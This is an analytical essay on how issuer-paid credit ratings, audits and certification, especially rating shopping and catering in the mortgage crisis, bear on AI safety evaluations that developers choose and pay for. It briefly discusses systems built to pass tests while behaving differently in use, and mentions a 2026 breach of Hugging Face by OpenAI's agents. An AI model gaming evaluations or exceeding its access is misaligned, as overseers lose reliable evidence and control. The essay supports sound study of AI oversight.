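# Rating shopping and issuer-paid assurance as a precedent for AI evaluations paid for by developers

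## What it means for the assessed party to choose and pay the assessor

Credit rating agencies grade bonds, auditors examine company accounts, and certifiers test products for the benefit of people who cannot judge these things themselves. The assessed party usually chooses and pays the assessor, an arrangement called issuer-pays after the companies and governments that issue bonds. It has had critics from the start, and they multiplied after 2008, when mortgage securities with top ratings collapsed. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now invite outside organisations to test their systems, often on terms the developers set, and several writers on AI policy cite the rating agencies as a warning. How far the warning applies depends on what goes wrong when the assessed party chooses and pays the assessor, and on whether the same things can go wrong with AI.

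Assurance involves three parties. The assessed party issues the bond, makes the product or trains the AI model. The assessor judges it. The relying party, who may be an investor, a customer, a regulator or a member of the public, acts on that judgment. *The five elements*, guidance from ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute of England and Wales, calls these parties the "responsible party", the "practitioner" and the "intended users". Under that guidance, an engagement counts as assurance only if at least one intended user is someone other than the responsible party. The guidance describes engagements in which the responsible party contracts with the practitioner and others in which the users do, so assurance does not require the assessed party to pay.

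A lender wants to know whether a borrower will repay, but the borrower knows far more about that than the lender does. White (2013) explains in *An Assessment of the Credit Rating Agencies* that a lender who cannot tell good borrowers from bad ones will end up with too many of the bad. Big banks can investigate for themselves. Small insurers and private savers mostly can't, and it would be wasteful for thousands of them to examine the same accounts, so they turn to a specialist. Sound borrowers also benefit from the specialist's opinion, because they want to prove that they are sound. Lenders and borrowers therefore both have some reason to pay the specialist.

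Secrecy is a further problem with AI. Developers have good reasons to keep some information private, such as protecting trade secrets and personal data and preventing misuse. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) acknowledges these reasons but warns that the same concerns can lead developers to evade scrutiny. It proposes that an outside auditor see the private material in confidence and check whether the developer's claims are accurate.

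People tend to read more into all of these assessments than the assessors claim. A credit rating is an agency's opinion on whether a borrower will pay. Standard & Poor's (S&P) gives its top grade, AAA, to issuers with an "extremely strong capacity to meet financial commitments". Its scale concerns the probability of default, whereas Moody's and Fitch also consider how much a lender would lose. The grades work best as a ranking. *The credit rating industry* (1994), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that the agencies ranked borrowers accurately by default risk, but that what a given grade meant varied between agencies and over time.

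A financial audit is one kind of assurance engagement, which the *2009 Auditing Handbook A005 Glossary* (2009) defines as one where a practitioner measures something against criteria and gives a conclusion meant to raise users' confidence in the result. An auditor of company accounts gives reasonable assurance that they contain no serious misstatement, but does not guarantee it. A badly run company can get a clean audit if its accounts accurately report how badly it is doing. A product certificate is narrower still. ISO, the international standards body, describes certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process or service "meets specific requirements", so a certificate does not cover hazards that those requirements omit.

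AI safety evaluations have no settled form. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes model audits as a mix of structured tests (evaluations) and deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave (red teaming). Government AI safety institutes do this work, as do private organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. Evaluators can report only that a given version of a model did or did not do certain things in the tests they ran, with the access and time they had. A negative result is weak evidence of safety if the testers were bad at drawing out what the model could do. Some developers claim to be better at this than outsiders, but they also have the most to lose from a bad result.

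### How bond issuers came to pay

John Moody published the first public bond ratings in 1909 and sold them to investors in manuals. His competitors did the same. In 1936 US bank regulators barred banks from buying bonds that the recognised manuals classed as speculative, and insurance and pension regulators later adopted similar rules, so issuers came to need a good rating to reach a large group of buyers.

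The agencies then changed who paid. S&P decided to charge municipal issuers in 1968, and when the *New York Times* asked one of its vice presidents whether the fees might create a conflict of interest, he said they would not. For corporate bonds, Moody's made the switch in 1970 and S&P in July 1974, according to Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*

White cautions that nobody has thoroughly explored why the agencies switched from charging investors to charging issuers, but the usual explanation is the photocopier. Once investors could cheaply copy and share a manual, the agencies had trouble charging for it, and news reports at the time described them struggling to raise enough revenue from subscribers. The magazine Regulation (2002) also cites the 1970 bankruptcy of the Penn Central railroad, which frightened the bond market and made issuers more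 willing to pay for a rating. After that default, investors wanted deeper research, which costs more. It is hard to say how much each factor contributed, particularly because regulation had already given issuers a reason to pay.

The investor-pays model had a serious problem of its own, because people could copy ratings without paying for them. In *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, Cole and Cooley (2023) use a formal model to show that having investors pay is efficient if the agency can prevent this. Otherwise the market produces too little information. By 2013 only one of the ten agencies registered with the US securities regulator, Egan-Jones, still charged investors alone. Kroll and Morningstar had each bought a small investor-funded agency and were moving towards issuer fees.

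A published AI evaluation has the same weakness as a rating manual, in that anyone can read it without paying. The developer also controls access to the model, so even a relying party that has chosen an assessor and can afford to pay it cannot commission a deep examination without the developer's permission.

### Four routes to a lenient result

An assessed party can get a better assessment than it deserves in at least four ways, and three of them work even when every assessor is honest. Critics of issuer-pays often write as if its only defect were that payment gradually corrupts assessors.

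Rating shopping means seeking opinions from several assessors and using only the most favourable. Suppose two agencies are equally careful and each sometimes errs by a grade in either direction. An issuer that consults both and uses the higher grade will, on average, appear more creditworthy than it is, even though neither agency deliberately inflated its grade.

Catering requires a compromised assessor, one that lowers its own standard to win or keep a client. The Mercatus Center's *A Brief History of Credit Rating Agencies* raises the worry that an agency might shade its rating upward to stop the issuer from going elsewhere. This can happen without anyone lying outright, because an analyst who gives the client the benefit of every doubt can inflate a rating without noticing. White points out that the agency can also put pressure on the issuer, by threatening to publish a harsh, unrequested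 rating if the issuer won't pay.

Selective release means publishing some commissioned assessments and withholding others because of their results. It resembles shopping but needs only one assessor. A developer could commission ten tests from a single scrupulous laboratory and publish accurate reports of only the seven that went well.

The assessed party can also design the product to fit the test, as with an engine whose software reduces emissions only during testing. The assessor then reports its measurements accurately, but they are a poor guide to how the product behaves in use. Who pays the assessor hardly matters here, because a government laboratory with a fixed test is as easy to fool as a hired one, and perhaps easier if it publishes its procedure in advance.

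It is hard to tell from ratings data whether an agency has softer standards or issuers avoid it when they expect a low grade. Cantor and Packer (1996), in *Multiple ratings and credit standards*, tried to do so with corporate bond ratings from the end of 1993, when the smaller "third" agencies tended to give higher grades than Moody's and S&P. The third agencies might have had softer standards, possibly to please the issuers who bought the ratings, or issuers who expected a low grade from a third agency might never have asked for one. Cantor and Packer found that this selection by issuers could account for at most half of the average gap. The rest looks like a real difference in standards, but its size doesn't show whether the third agencies were trying to please issuers or honestly viewed the risk differently.

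### The argument and what would test it

Applied to AI, the case against issuer-pays assessment runs like this:

1. Developers choose who assesses their systems.
2. Assessors depend on developers for money, or for access to the systems.
3. Some assessors are stricter than others.
4. Relying parties cannot see the difference.
5. When an assessor is wrong, the error surfaces late or never.
6. So lenient assessment is favoured, and developers release systems that only look safe.

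Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, stresses this problem with independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government would license to assess AI developers. An IVO that depends on repeat business has reason to grade leniently, and a developer that shops around will find a lenient one.

Whether developers choose their assessors is the easiest point to check, because it is set out in contracts and statutes. Weil writes that under the main IVO proposals, developers would typically both select and pay the assessor. It would be evidence against developer choice if a regulator assigned assessors or public bodies ran their own tests. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) lists conflicts of interest in auditor selection among the risks of general-purpose AI and proposes early access for auditors whom the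 developer did not pick. The power to refuse an assessor also matters, because a developer that can turn away anyone it dislikes has most of the power of choice, even if someone else draws up the list.

An assessor's dependence on a developer is harder to establish. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) raises concerns about nondisclosure agreements, financial conflicts and competition for work among auditors whom technology companies retain. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) adds that developers decide who can examine a model and in what form, and that researchers who probe too hard risk losing access or facing legal threats. An assessor that takes no fee can therefore still depend heavily on the developer. It would help to know what share of an assessor's income comes from one developer, and what happened to assessors after they published something damaging. If they kept their contracts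 and access, that would count against the premise that they are dependent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that AEF-1, a standard for AI evaluations, already requires disclosure of financial dependence, which would supply some of this evidence.

For an assessor's dependence on the payer to matter, it also has to change the results. S&P's switch to charging issuers provides a natural experiment. Jiang and colleagues found that S&P's ratings rose relative to Moody's after the switch, but only for bonds where the fee or the issuer's stake in a better grade was likely to be larger. This pattern suggests that S&P became more lenient towards the issuers paying it. However, *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that issuer-paid ratings became relatively more accurate and timely predictors of default than investor-paid ones, and interpreted the higher grades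 as better informed. A rise in grades after a change of payer therefore does not prove leniency without evidence that the higher grades were wrong.

Researchers could test whether AI assessors differ in strictness by giving several of them the same model and the same access, then comparing their conclusions. A consistent gap would support the claim that they do. Random disagreement would not, but it would still let developers shop for a favorable assessment, since shopping requires only that opinions vary. For competition to reward lenient assessors with more business, some assessors must be reliably more lenient than others.

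The bond market offers mixed evidence on whether relying parties can tell lenient assessors from strict ones. Cantor and Packer observed that financial regulators treated the same letter grade from different agencies as the same level of risk, a clear case of missing the difference. But bond buyers are mostly financial institutions, and according to the Mercatus Center history, it is reasonable to expect that they could work out which advisers are reliable if regulators let them choose. Prices would reflect this, because investors who recognized that an agency was lenient would demand higher interest on the bonds it graded. Relying parties may also see the difference but have no reason to care, because a rule rewards them for holding the letter grade and nobody asks which agency gave it. A customer of an AI developer who needs a certificate to satisfy a procurement department may be in that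 position.

Bond ratings should be easy to check after the fact, because a missed payment is a recorded default that anyone can compare with the earlier rating. Yet according to White, the two decades after the switch to issuer fees passed without any noticeable case of an agency giving in to an issuer, and the agencies had a reputation for toughness. Then the major agencies rated Enron's bonds investment grade until five days before its bankruptcy in 2001, and the failures of the mortgage ratings followed. The quiet decades may show that reputation kept the agencies honest for a long time, or that a weakness can stay hidden for years when business is good. The comparable evidence for AI would be a record of failures that someone could match to earlier assessments. Some failures do become public quickly, such as the July 2026 breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which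 Weil discusses. However, an incident helps to score an assessor only if it contradicts something the assessor said earlier.

Even if all five premises hold, the conclusion does not follow automatically. The standard reply is that an assessor will protect its reputation even against a paying client, because nobody will buy grades that nobody believes. This reply is a good one where relying parties notice leniency, or where errors come to light while the assessor still has something to lose, so the argument depends mostly on the premises about what relying parties can see and how soon. If assessors turned out not to depend on developers, much of the case for catering would fail, but shopping, selective release and building to the test could all continue.

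Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the American product-safety certifier, is the favourite example of defenders of private certification. Manufacturers pay for its tests, and its mark is widely trusted. Weil argues that this is because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might burn, so they want a serious test, whereas much of the harm from advanced AI would fall on people who didn't buy it. He also points out that UL began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned. This seems right but incomplete, because buyers who want a serious test must still be able to recognise one, and Weil doesn't explain how they do so with UL today. UL at least shows that a certifier paid by the companies it assesses can keep a good reputation for a very long time.

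The last step in the argument, that lenient assessment leads to the release of unsafe systems, needs separate evidence. It requires that someone would have acted on a worse result by delaying the release, refusing to buy the system or imposing a penalty. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) treats meaningful consequences for failure as necessary for auditing to support trust. If the developer would have released the system whatever the assessor found, and no customer or regulator would have objected, a stricter report would not have delayed the release.

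## How choosing the best of several opinions inflates ratings

How much an issuer gains by shopping among honest assessors depends on how much their opinions vary. Suppose each assessor reports a product's true quality plus a random error. The errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, so about two-thirds of opinions fall within σ of the truth. A single opinion is then right on average, but the highest of several is too high on average because choosing the highest favors upward errors.

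If the errors are independent, the best of two opinions exceeds the truth by 0.56σ on average, the best of three by 0.85σ and the best of five by 1.16σ. On a 100-point scale with a σ of 10, an issuer that consults three assessors and publishes only the highest score can expect to gain eight or nine points. The third opinion adds 0.28σ, and the fourth and fifth together add only 0.32σ, so an issuer can get much of the benefit in a market with just two or three assessors.

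Shopping can matter even more when the result is a pass or a fail. If a product's true quality is one σ below the pass mark, a single assessor passes it 16% of the time, which is how often a normal error exceeds one σ. Three assessors all fail it about 60% of the time (0.84 × 0.84 × 0.84), so at least one passes it about 40% of the time. With five assessors, the chance of at least one pass is 58%, so the product is more likely than not to get a certificate it doesn't deserve, even if every assessor does the work properly. The issuer can also stop at the first pass, which saves fees without changing the odds.

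Assessors often make the same mistakes because they rely on the same data or methods. If the errors of every pair of assessors have a correlation of ρ, each error can be split into a part that all the assessors share and a part specific to that assessor. Shopping exploits only the specific part, which has a standard deviation of σ√(1−ρ), so the average gain is √(1−ρ) times what it would be with independent errors. The table below gives the results for independent errors and for a correlation of 0.5.

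| Assessors consulted | Average excess, independent errors | Average excess, correlation 0.5 | Chance of at least one pass, independent errors | Chance of at least one pass, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 0.40σ | 29% | 25% |
| 3 | 0.85σ | 0.60σ | 40% | 32% |
| 5 | 1.16σ | 0.82σ | 58% | 41% |

For the substandard product, five assessors with a correlation of 0.5 help the issuer about as much as three independent ones. At a correlation of 0.9, the average gain from shopping is about two-thirds smaller than with independent assessors. But correlation doesn't make the assessors more accurate. If they all use the same faulty method, they will give similar wrong ratings, and the issuer will gain little by shopping among them.

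These figures show how far the best opinion exceeds the truth, but a relying party is misled only if it takes that opinion at face value. An investor who knew that an issuer had consulted three agencies with independent errors could subtract 0.85σ from the best rating. Economists' models of rating shopping differ mainly in whether investors can make such a correction.

### Why complexity sets off shopping

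For decades after issuers began paying for ratings, upgrades were more common than downgrades. If the original ratings had been too generous, we would expect the opposite. Anyone who blames shopping for the inflated ratings of the 2000s therefore has to explain why it didn't inflate them earlier. *Ratings shopping and asset complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) proposes that the assets became harder to judge.

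In their model, each agency makes an unbiased forecast of an asset's value. The issuer sees several forecasts, discloses the most favourable and then auctions the asset. Forecasts for a simple asset are close together, so the issuer gains little by choosing among them, but they spread out as assets become more complex, and shopping eventually becomes worthwhile. The incentive to shop can therefore appear after decades without it, even if the agencies are as honest as before and the same parties pay them.

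In the pass-mark example, suppose a product is 10 points below the pass mark. If σ is 5, one assessor passes it 2% of the time, and at least one of three passes it 7% of the time. If σ is 10, the figures are 16% and 40%. Doubling the noise therefore raises the benefit of consulting three assessors instead of one from about 4 percentage points to about 25. The change is more abrupt with letter grades, because agencies that disagree only slightly will often give the same letter, and the issuer then can't get a better grade by choosing among them.

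The result disappears if assets are simple, or if investors understand how the issuer chose the rating and discount it accordingly. Kronlund (2019), in *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?*, found the strongest signs of shopping among complex bonds, as the theory predicts, but also found that investors demanded higher yields on bonds with inflated ratings. The effect of complexity also depends on how it changes the correlation between agencies' errors. If a difficult asset leads every agency to use the same data and modelling assumptions, their opinions may be less accurate without being much more spread out. For example, if σ doubled while the correlation rose from zero to 0.75, the average gain from shopping would not change.

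### Why two agencies can do worse than one

In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, agencies never lie. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) allows them to, so it covers catering as well as shopping. An investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and only bad ones can default. The agency posts a fee, receives a signal about the investment that is right more often than not, and shows the issuer its report. The issuer pays only if it wants the report published, so an agency earns nothing from an unfavourable one.

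Some investors are sophisticated and understand these incentives. The rest are trusting, so they take a published rating at face value and think no worse of an investment if they see no rating. They may have reasons to do this. Bolton and colleagues suggest that trusting investors could be pension fund managers whose pay depends little on how the investments turn out, and that rules requiring managers to buy highly rated assets could have the same effect.

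The agency is honest only to protect its reputation. If it receives a bad signal, reports a good one and the investment defaults, investors find out and ignore its ratings from then on. The agency therefore compares its fee with the expected cost of getting caught. Suppose its signals are right 80% of the time, a bad investment defaults 25% of the time and its future business is worth 100. The expected cost of lying is 0.8 × 0.25 × 100, or 20, so lying is profitable at any fee above 20. Issuers will pay more for a good rating when there are more trusting investors to sell to. Agencies are therefore most likely to inflate ratings in a boom, when many investors are trusting and few investments default.

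Now suppose that reputation matters enough to keep every agency honest. An issuer facing a single agency can withhold a bad report, but has no good one to publish instead. With two agencies, whenever they disagree, it can publish the good report and withhold the bad one that could have corrected it. If each agency's signal is independently right 80% of the time, a bad investment gets a good report from a single agency 20% of the time, but from at least one of two agencies 36% of the time. Trusting investors then buy too much. Issuers also set prices that keep sophisticated investors out when it would be better for them to buy.

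Under the model's assumptions, an honest monopoly always produces a larger total surplus than two honest competitors. (Total surplus is the combined gain of investors, issuers and agencies, as a sophisticated investor would calculate it.) But two honest agencies produce a larger surplus than a monopolist that inflates its ratings, and agencies that inflate are worse than no agencies at all. Competition would therefore help if it made agencies honest. A monopolist can charge more for a good rating, so it has more to gain from lying, although it probably also has more future business to lose. In the basic model, there are cases where a monopolist would lie and two competitors would be honest, but only when few investors are trusting. Bolton and colleagues also tried a two-period version, in which the value of a reputation comes from the fees it will earn later. In that version, the condition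 for honesty was the same with one agency as with two, so competition did not make agencies more honest.

This result depends on enough investors being trusting, and shopping disappears if every investor is sophisticated, so I would not read it as a general case for monopoly.

 

Requiring every issuer to buy ratings from both agencies would also remove the problem, because the issuer could not choose between them and neither agency's fee would depend on what it reported. Charging the fee before the agency does its work removes the agency's reason to lie, but the issuer can still withhold a bad report, so Bolton and colleagues would combine upfront fees with compulsory disclosure of every rating. Even then, an agency that is paid whatever it reports has little reason to work carefully, and they conclude that someone would have to oversee its methods.

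The weakest assumption is that investors can always tell, after a default, whether the agency lied or made an honest mistake. Bolton and colleagues themselves call it "somewhat extreme". If investors couldn't tell the difference, an agency could pass off a lie as a mistake, and concern for its reputation would restrain it less.

### Why rational investors are not enough

*Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* (Sangiorgi and Spatt, 2015) shows that rating shopping can survive even when every investor is rational, provided that investors cannot see which agencies the issuer approached. Replacing trusting investors with more skeptical ones might therefore not end it.

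Their model has two agencies that report honestly but make independent mistakes. The issuer initially knows no more about its project than investors do, and it buys ratings one at a time. The average project loses money, so investors won't fund a project without a good rating. For society, the first rating is worth its cost, but a second is not.

Issuers stop shopping for ratings when investors can see which ratings they bought, even if investors can't see the results. Investors assume that any unpublished rating is low, because the issuer would have published a high one. Hiding a rating therefore gains the issuer nothing, so it buys a single rating and goes ahead only if that rating is high.

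When these purchases are secret, an issuer with one high rating has a reason to buy another. If the second is also high, the issuer publishes both and sells the project for more. If it is low, the issuer publishes only the first. Investors who see a single high rating cannot tell whether the issuer is hiding a low one, so they pay less for the project, which makes a second high rating even more valuable.

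Sangiorgi and Spatt illustrate this with a case in which 40% of projects are good, a good project returns twice the money invested, a bad one returns nothing, and each rating is right 90% of the time. If issuers disclosed every rating, a project with a single high rating would fail 14% of the time. In the shopping equilibrium, issuers whose first rating is high secretly buy a second one 68% of the time. These numbers imply that when an issuer publishes a single high rating, there is a 31% chance that it is hiding a low one and a 29% chance that the project will fail. Investors allow for this by paying 1.43 per unit invested, instead of the 1.71 they would pay under full disclosure.

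Investors therefore pay a fair price on average, but the economy still loses because some bad projects get funded. A project with one high and one low rating fails 60% of the time, and nobody who saw both ratings would fund it. The issuer can still sell it at a profit by showing only the high rating, because investors cannot distinguish it from better projects with a single high rating. Issuers as a group also lose, since they would be better off if they could prove they hadn't shopped. The agencies gain by selling extra ratings. When Sangiorgi and Spatt let each agency decide whether to reveal its contacts with issuers, the efficient arrangement, in which agencies disclose them, no longer held, because the agency with higher costs could charge more by keeping its contacts secret. Assessors may therefore be unwilling to volunteer this information.

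Shopping also disappears from this model if ratings are perfectly accurate, because a second rating adds nothing, or if fees are too high for a second to be worth buying. Making contacts visible is more practical, but it works only if investors draw the right conclusion from a missing rating. The trusting investors in Bolton and colleagues' model would not, so protecting them requires publishing the ratings themselves.

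What counts as a contact can also be unclear. Sangiorgi and Spatt note that issuers and agencies have some discretion over whether to call something a rating or a preliminary assessment. Bolton and colleagues quote Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's Investors Service, acknowledging in 2008 that there was a lot of shopping and that the market didn't know which agencies had seen a deal without being hired to rate it.

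### What to measure among AI evaluators

Estimating how much a developer could gain by shopping for AI evaluations requires knowing how much evaluators' opinions vary, how correlated their errors are and how many evaluators developers approach. It is unclear whether anyone has measured any of these.

The spread of opinions is the easiest to measure. Having several evaluators assess the same model would show how far they disagree, as well as whether some are stricter than others, provided they all answered the same question on the same scale. The higher of two scores exceeds their average by half the gap between them, so if two evaluators typically differ by 12 points, publishing only the higher score raises a developer's result by 6 points compared with publishing the average. This calculation doesn't require knowing how dangerous the system really is. It also doesn't require a separate estimate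 of the correlation between the evaluators' errors, because errors they share cancel out when one score is subtracted from the other.

The evaluators must be answering the same question for the comparison to work. If they test for different dangers, their reports may differ even though the evaluators don't disagree. The comparison would also have to cover several systems, because an evaluator that was lenient once may not be consistently lenient.

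To measure how correlated evaluators' errors are, researchers need some way to know which evaluations were wrong, which is difficult when failures seldom come to light. They could get round this by training a system with a known flaw and recording which evaluators miss it, and whether they tend to miss it together. Evaluators that use the same public tests, or have the same restricted access, may well make highly correlated errors. That would limit how much a developer could gain by shopping for a favourable evaluation, but a second evaluator would also offer little protection against the first one's mistakes.

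Only the developers and evaluators know how many evaluators were approached. Counting published reports won't show this, since in Sangiorgi and Spatt's model an issuer that publishes two high ratings may have bought the second hoping to hide it if it was low. A useful count would include evaluators that gave only a preliminary view and those whose work was never published. There may be few organisations that can test the most advanced systems, which would keep the number low, but a developer can shop for ratings with as few as two evaluators.

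## How mortgage securities came to carry inflated ratings

Skreta and Veldkamp expected rating shopping to appear when assets become hard to judge, and bonds made from American home loans were among the hardest assets of the 2000s to judge. To make these bonds, called mortgage-backed securities, an investment bank puts several thousand mortgages into a trust and sells bonds that pay investors out of the homeowners' monthly payments. Government-sponsored companies such as Fannie Mae guaranteed many of the bonds built from ordinary loans. Bonds built from loans to people with poor credit or unproven incomes had no such guarantee, so buyers relied on the ratings.

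The bank divides the bonds into tranches, classes that lose money in a fixed order. *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom* (Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery, 2010) gives the example of a $1 billion pool in which the most senior $850 million of bonds carry a AAA rating. The remaining 15%, called the subordination, takes the first losses. If defaults cost the pool $100 million, the junior investors absorb all of it and the AAA investors are repaid in full. If defaults cost $200 million, the junior bonds are worthless and the AAA investors lose $50 million. Senior bonds pay the least interest, so the bank usually wants the AAA tranche to be as large as the rating agency will allow.

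The agency estimates how much the pool could lose in a very bad case and asks for at least that much subordination. As an illustration, say each loan has a 10% chance of defaulting, a default loses half the loan, and AAA bonds may take a loss only one time in 1,000. If borrowers' fortunes were independent, a very large pool would lose close to 5% every time, and the bank could sell almost 95% of it as AAA. But many borrowers lose their jobs in the same recession, and house prices fall for many of them at once. A common model, the Gaussian copula, represents this with a correlation ρ between borrowers' fortunes. In a large pool, the share of loans that default in the one-in-1,000 case is

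Φ[(Φ⁻¹(0.10) + 3.09√ρ) / √(1 − ρ)]

where Φ is the normal distribution function, Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, and 3.09 is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds one time in 1,000. With ρ at 0.05, 27% of the loans default and the pool loses 13.6%, so about 86% of it can be AAA.

The lower tranches were harder to sell. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for Congress, explains that collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) solved this problem. A CDO bought lower-rated tranches from many mortgage deals, pooled them and cut the pool into tranches again, and the agencies rated most of the result AAA. The AAA ratings were justified only if the lower tranches of different deals would not all fail together.

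### How a bank obtained a rating

*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) describes the usual steps for rating a CDO. The bank sent an outline of the deal to a business manager at one or more agencies while its sales staff were already seeking investors. That manager passed the outline to an analytical manager, and the agency's business and analytical sides decided whether to take the job. The analysts often had to work from a projection of the pool because the bank had not finished buying the assets. They argued over assumptions with the bank's structurers, who had free access to the agency's software and usually knew roughly what rating to expect.

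The bank therefore saw a shadow rating before it committed. If it didn't like the rating and couldn't change the analysts' minds, it could pay a small fee to break the contract and try another agency, and investors would not learn what the first agency had concluded. A full rating for a typical deal seems to have cost about $500,000, so most of the agency's income depended on giving a rating the bank would accept.

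The agencies did not discuss their assumptions with each other, but a banker could selectively tell one agency what the other was thinking, according to *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013). The paper quotes Eric Kolchinsky, who ran a group at Moody's that rated CDOs. He told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he had managed to refuse only one deal in his time there, a particularly questionable one, and that the banker still got two AAA ratings with the help of another agency.

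### What became of the AAA ratings

Between 2000 and 2007 Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of residential mortgage securities and $736 billion of CDOs, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*. Homeowners began to default in large numbers in 2006. The commission estimated that by April 2010 Moody's had downgraded to junk 73% of the mortgage-backed securities it had rated AAA in 2006.

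Moody's and S&P downgraded hundreds of subprime securities over a few days in July 2007, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 report by a US Senate subcommittee. On one day in January 2008, S&P downgraded or put on watch more than 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 CDOs. The downgrades were also unusually large. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) found that the average downgrade of a structured security in 2007 and 2008 was five or six notches on the rating scale. The average for corporate bonds was 1.8 notches in the 2001–02 recession.

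The Senate report concludes that analysts at both agencies knew the mortgage market was getting riskier. *Goldman, Ratings Agencies and Others Blasted in Senate Report for "Crappy" MBS*, a summary in the trade magazine National Mortgage Professional, cites internal emails showing that staff knew their ratings would not "hold" and delayed tougher criteria. Banks also pressured the agencies directly. One banker, who had heard that S&P might rate five notches below Moody's, wrote to an S&P analyst that this would kill S&P's residential business and might force the bank to use only Moody's and Fitch.

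Such messages show that the pressure was real and that some staff expected trouble. They are poor evidence of how often the agencies gave in to it, because investigators choose the worst ones. Griffin and Tang noted in 2009 that a Securities and Exchange Commission review of more than two million emails had produced only a few embarrassing ones, and S&P cited the same review in its defence. To find out whether the agencies gave in, researchers had to compare the ratings with those the agencies' own methods would have produced.

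### Tranches larger than the model allowed

Griffin and Tang studied 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, using data from one major rating agency. For each deal, they subtracted the share that the agency's model would have allowed to be AAA from the share that the agency actually rated AAA. In the 2009 version of the paper, the difference was positive in 84% of deals and averaged 12.1% of the deal. It was largest for the deals that did worst in the model. In the lowest fifth, the model allowed 42.6% of the deal to be AAA and the agency added another 26.8%. In the top fifth, the agency added essentially nothing.

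Griffin and Tang found that good reasons for overriding a model, such as an experienced CDO manager or an insurer's promise to cover losses, did not explain the analysts' adjustments. Deals with larger adjustments also suffered worse downgrades later, whereas adjustments based on sound private information should have made the ratings more accurate.

Griffin and Tang also found that the agency had departed from its published default standard. In the version published in 2012, they report that before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's standard for AA, the next grade down. In the earlier draft, this departure accounted for only an extra 2.7% of AAA. But combined with the adjustments, it left the average AAA tranche with only as much protection as a BBB tranche should have, and BBB is near the bottom of investment grade. This calculation uses the agency's own model,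 so it would hold even if the model had been perfect.

### Shopping or catering?

If banks were shopping for ratings, securities with only one rating should have done worse, because banks would have withheld a lower rating on some of them. Benmelech and Dlugosz tested this on 30,499 tranches held in 534 CDOs issued between 2005 and 2007. After controlling for the year and type of security, they found that tranches with one rating were 6.1 percentage points more likely to have been downgraded by January 2008. The gap was 13.8 points among tranches initially rated AAA, although another version of the test gave a smaller gap that could have been due to chance.

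Some of these issuers had reason to prefer S&P. When it rated CDOs backed by corporate debt, it assumed that companies in different industries had no tendency to fail together. In December 2005, after updating its criteria, S&P put tranches from 18 deals on a watch list, and 14 of the 18 had ratings from S&P alone. Mark Adelson, an analyst at Nomura, thought this was probably the result of rating shopping. This could have happened without S&P bending a rule for any client, because its standard assumption was generous and issuers knew it.

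Yet Benmelech and Dlugosz concluded that it was "not clear that rating shopping led to the ratings collapse". Only about 6% of the tranches in their sample had a single rating, and more than 80% had two or three.

Griffin and colleagues found nearly the opposite in 2,790 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, which they followed until June 2010. Investors treated a single rating as a warning sign, demanding about 0.05 percentage points more interest on AAA tranches that only one of Moody's and S&P had rated. But the single-rated deals turned out safer. Their odds of an event of default (a breach of conditions set out in the deal's prospectus) were 0.28 times those of deals with both ratings, or 0.37 times after allowing for the interest rate when the deal was issued.

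Benmelech and Dlugosz tracked the securities inside the CDOs until January 2008, before many of the worst downgrades. Griffin and colleagues tracked the CDOs' own tranches for longer. When they repeated their test on only the CDOs that held asset-backed securities, as in the earlier study, they still found that single-rated deals did better. Their longer follow-up makes their result more convincing for CDOs, but it doesn't overturn the earlier finding about the securities inside them. Banks may have shopped for ratings on ordinary mortgage bonds and relied on something else for CDOs.

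Griffin and colleagues think the agencies catered to issuers by loosening their ratings to match a competitor's. They obtained the detailed inputs that two agencies used to rate 716 CDOs. For the same deal, the agencies' default probabilities differed by 30.3% on average and their default correlations by 57.2%. In a common model, these differences changed the size of the AAA tranche by 10.5%. Yet among tranches that both agencies rated and at least one rated AAA, both gave AAA to 96.3% by value.

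The gap closed because each agency moved towards its rival. When Moody's model allowed 10% more AAA than S&P's, S&P went about 7% above its own model. When S&P's assumptions allowed 10% more, Moody's went up by only 3.5%. Agencies that rated honestly would have no reason to do this, even if issuers were shopping for ratings. S&P's adjustments could be innocent if it kept learning facts that its model left out and that happened to support Moody's view, but then they should have made its ratings more accurate. Instead, when the market collapsed, S&P cut its ratings by more than Moody's did on the deals where S&P had originally seen more risk.

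Griffin and colleagues' evidence has limits. Only 11.1% of their deals had a single rating, and banks may have sought two ratings for the deals that were hard to sell. Moody's later downgraded the deals it had rated by the same amount whether or not S&P had also rated them, once the researchers controlled for the interest rate at issue. They also point out that catering depends on shopping, since an agency has no reason to match its rival unless the client can leave. The detailed comparison of adjustments is stronger evidence than the count of ratings because it checks each agency against its own rules.

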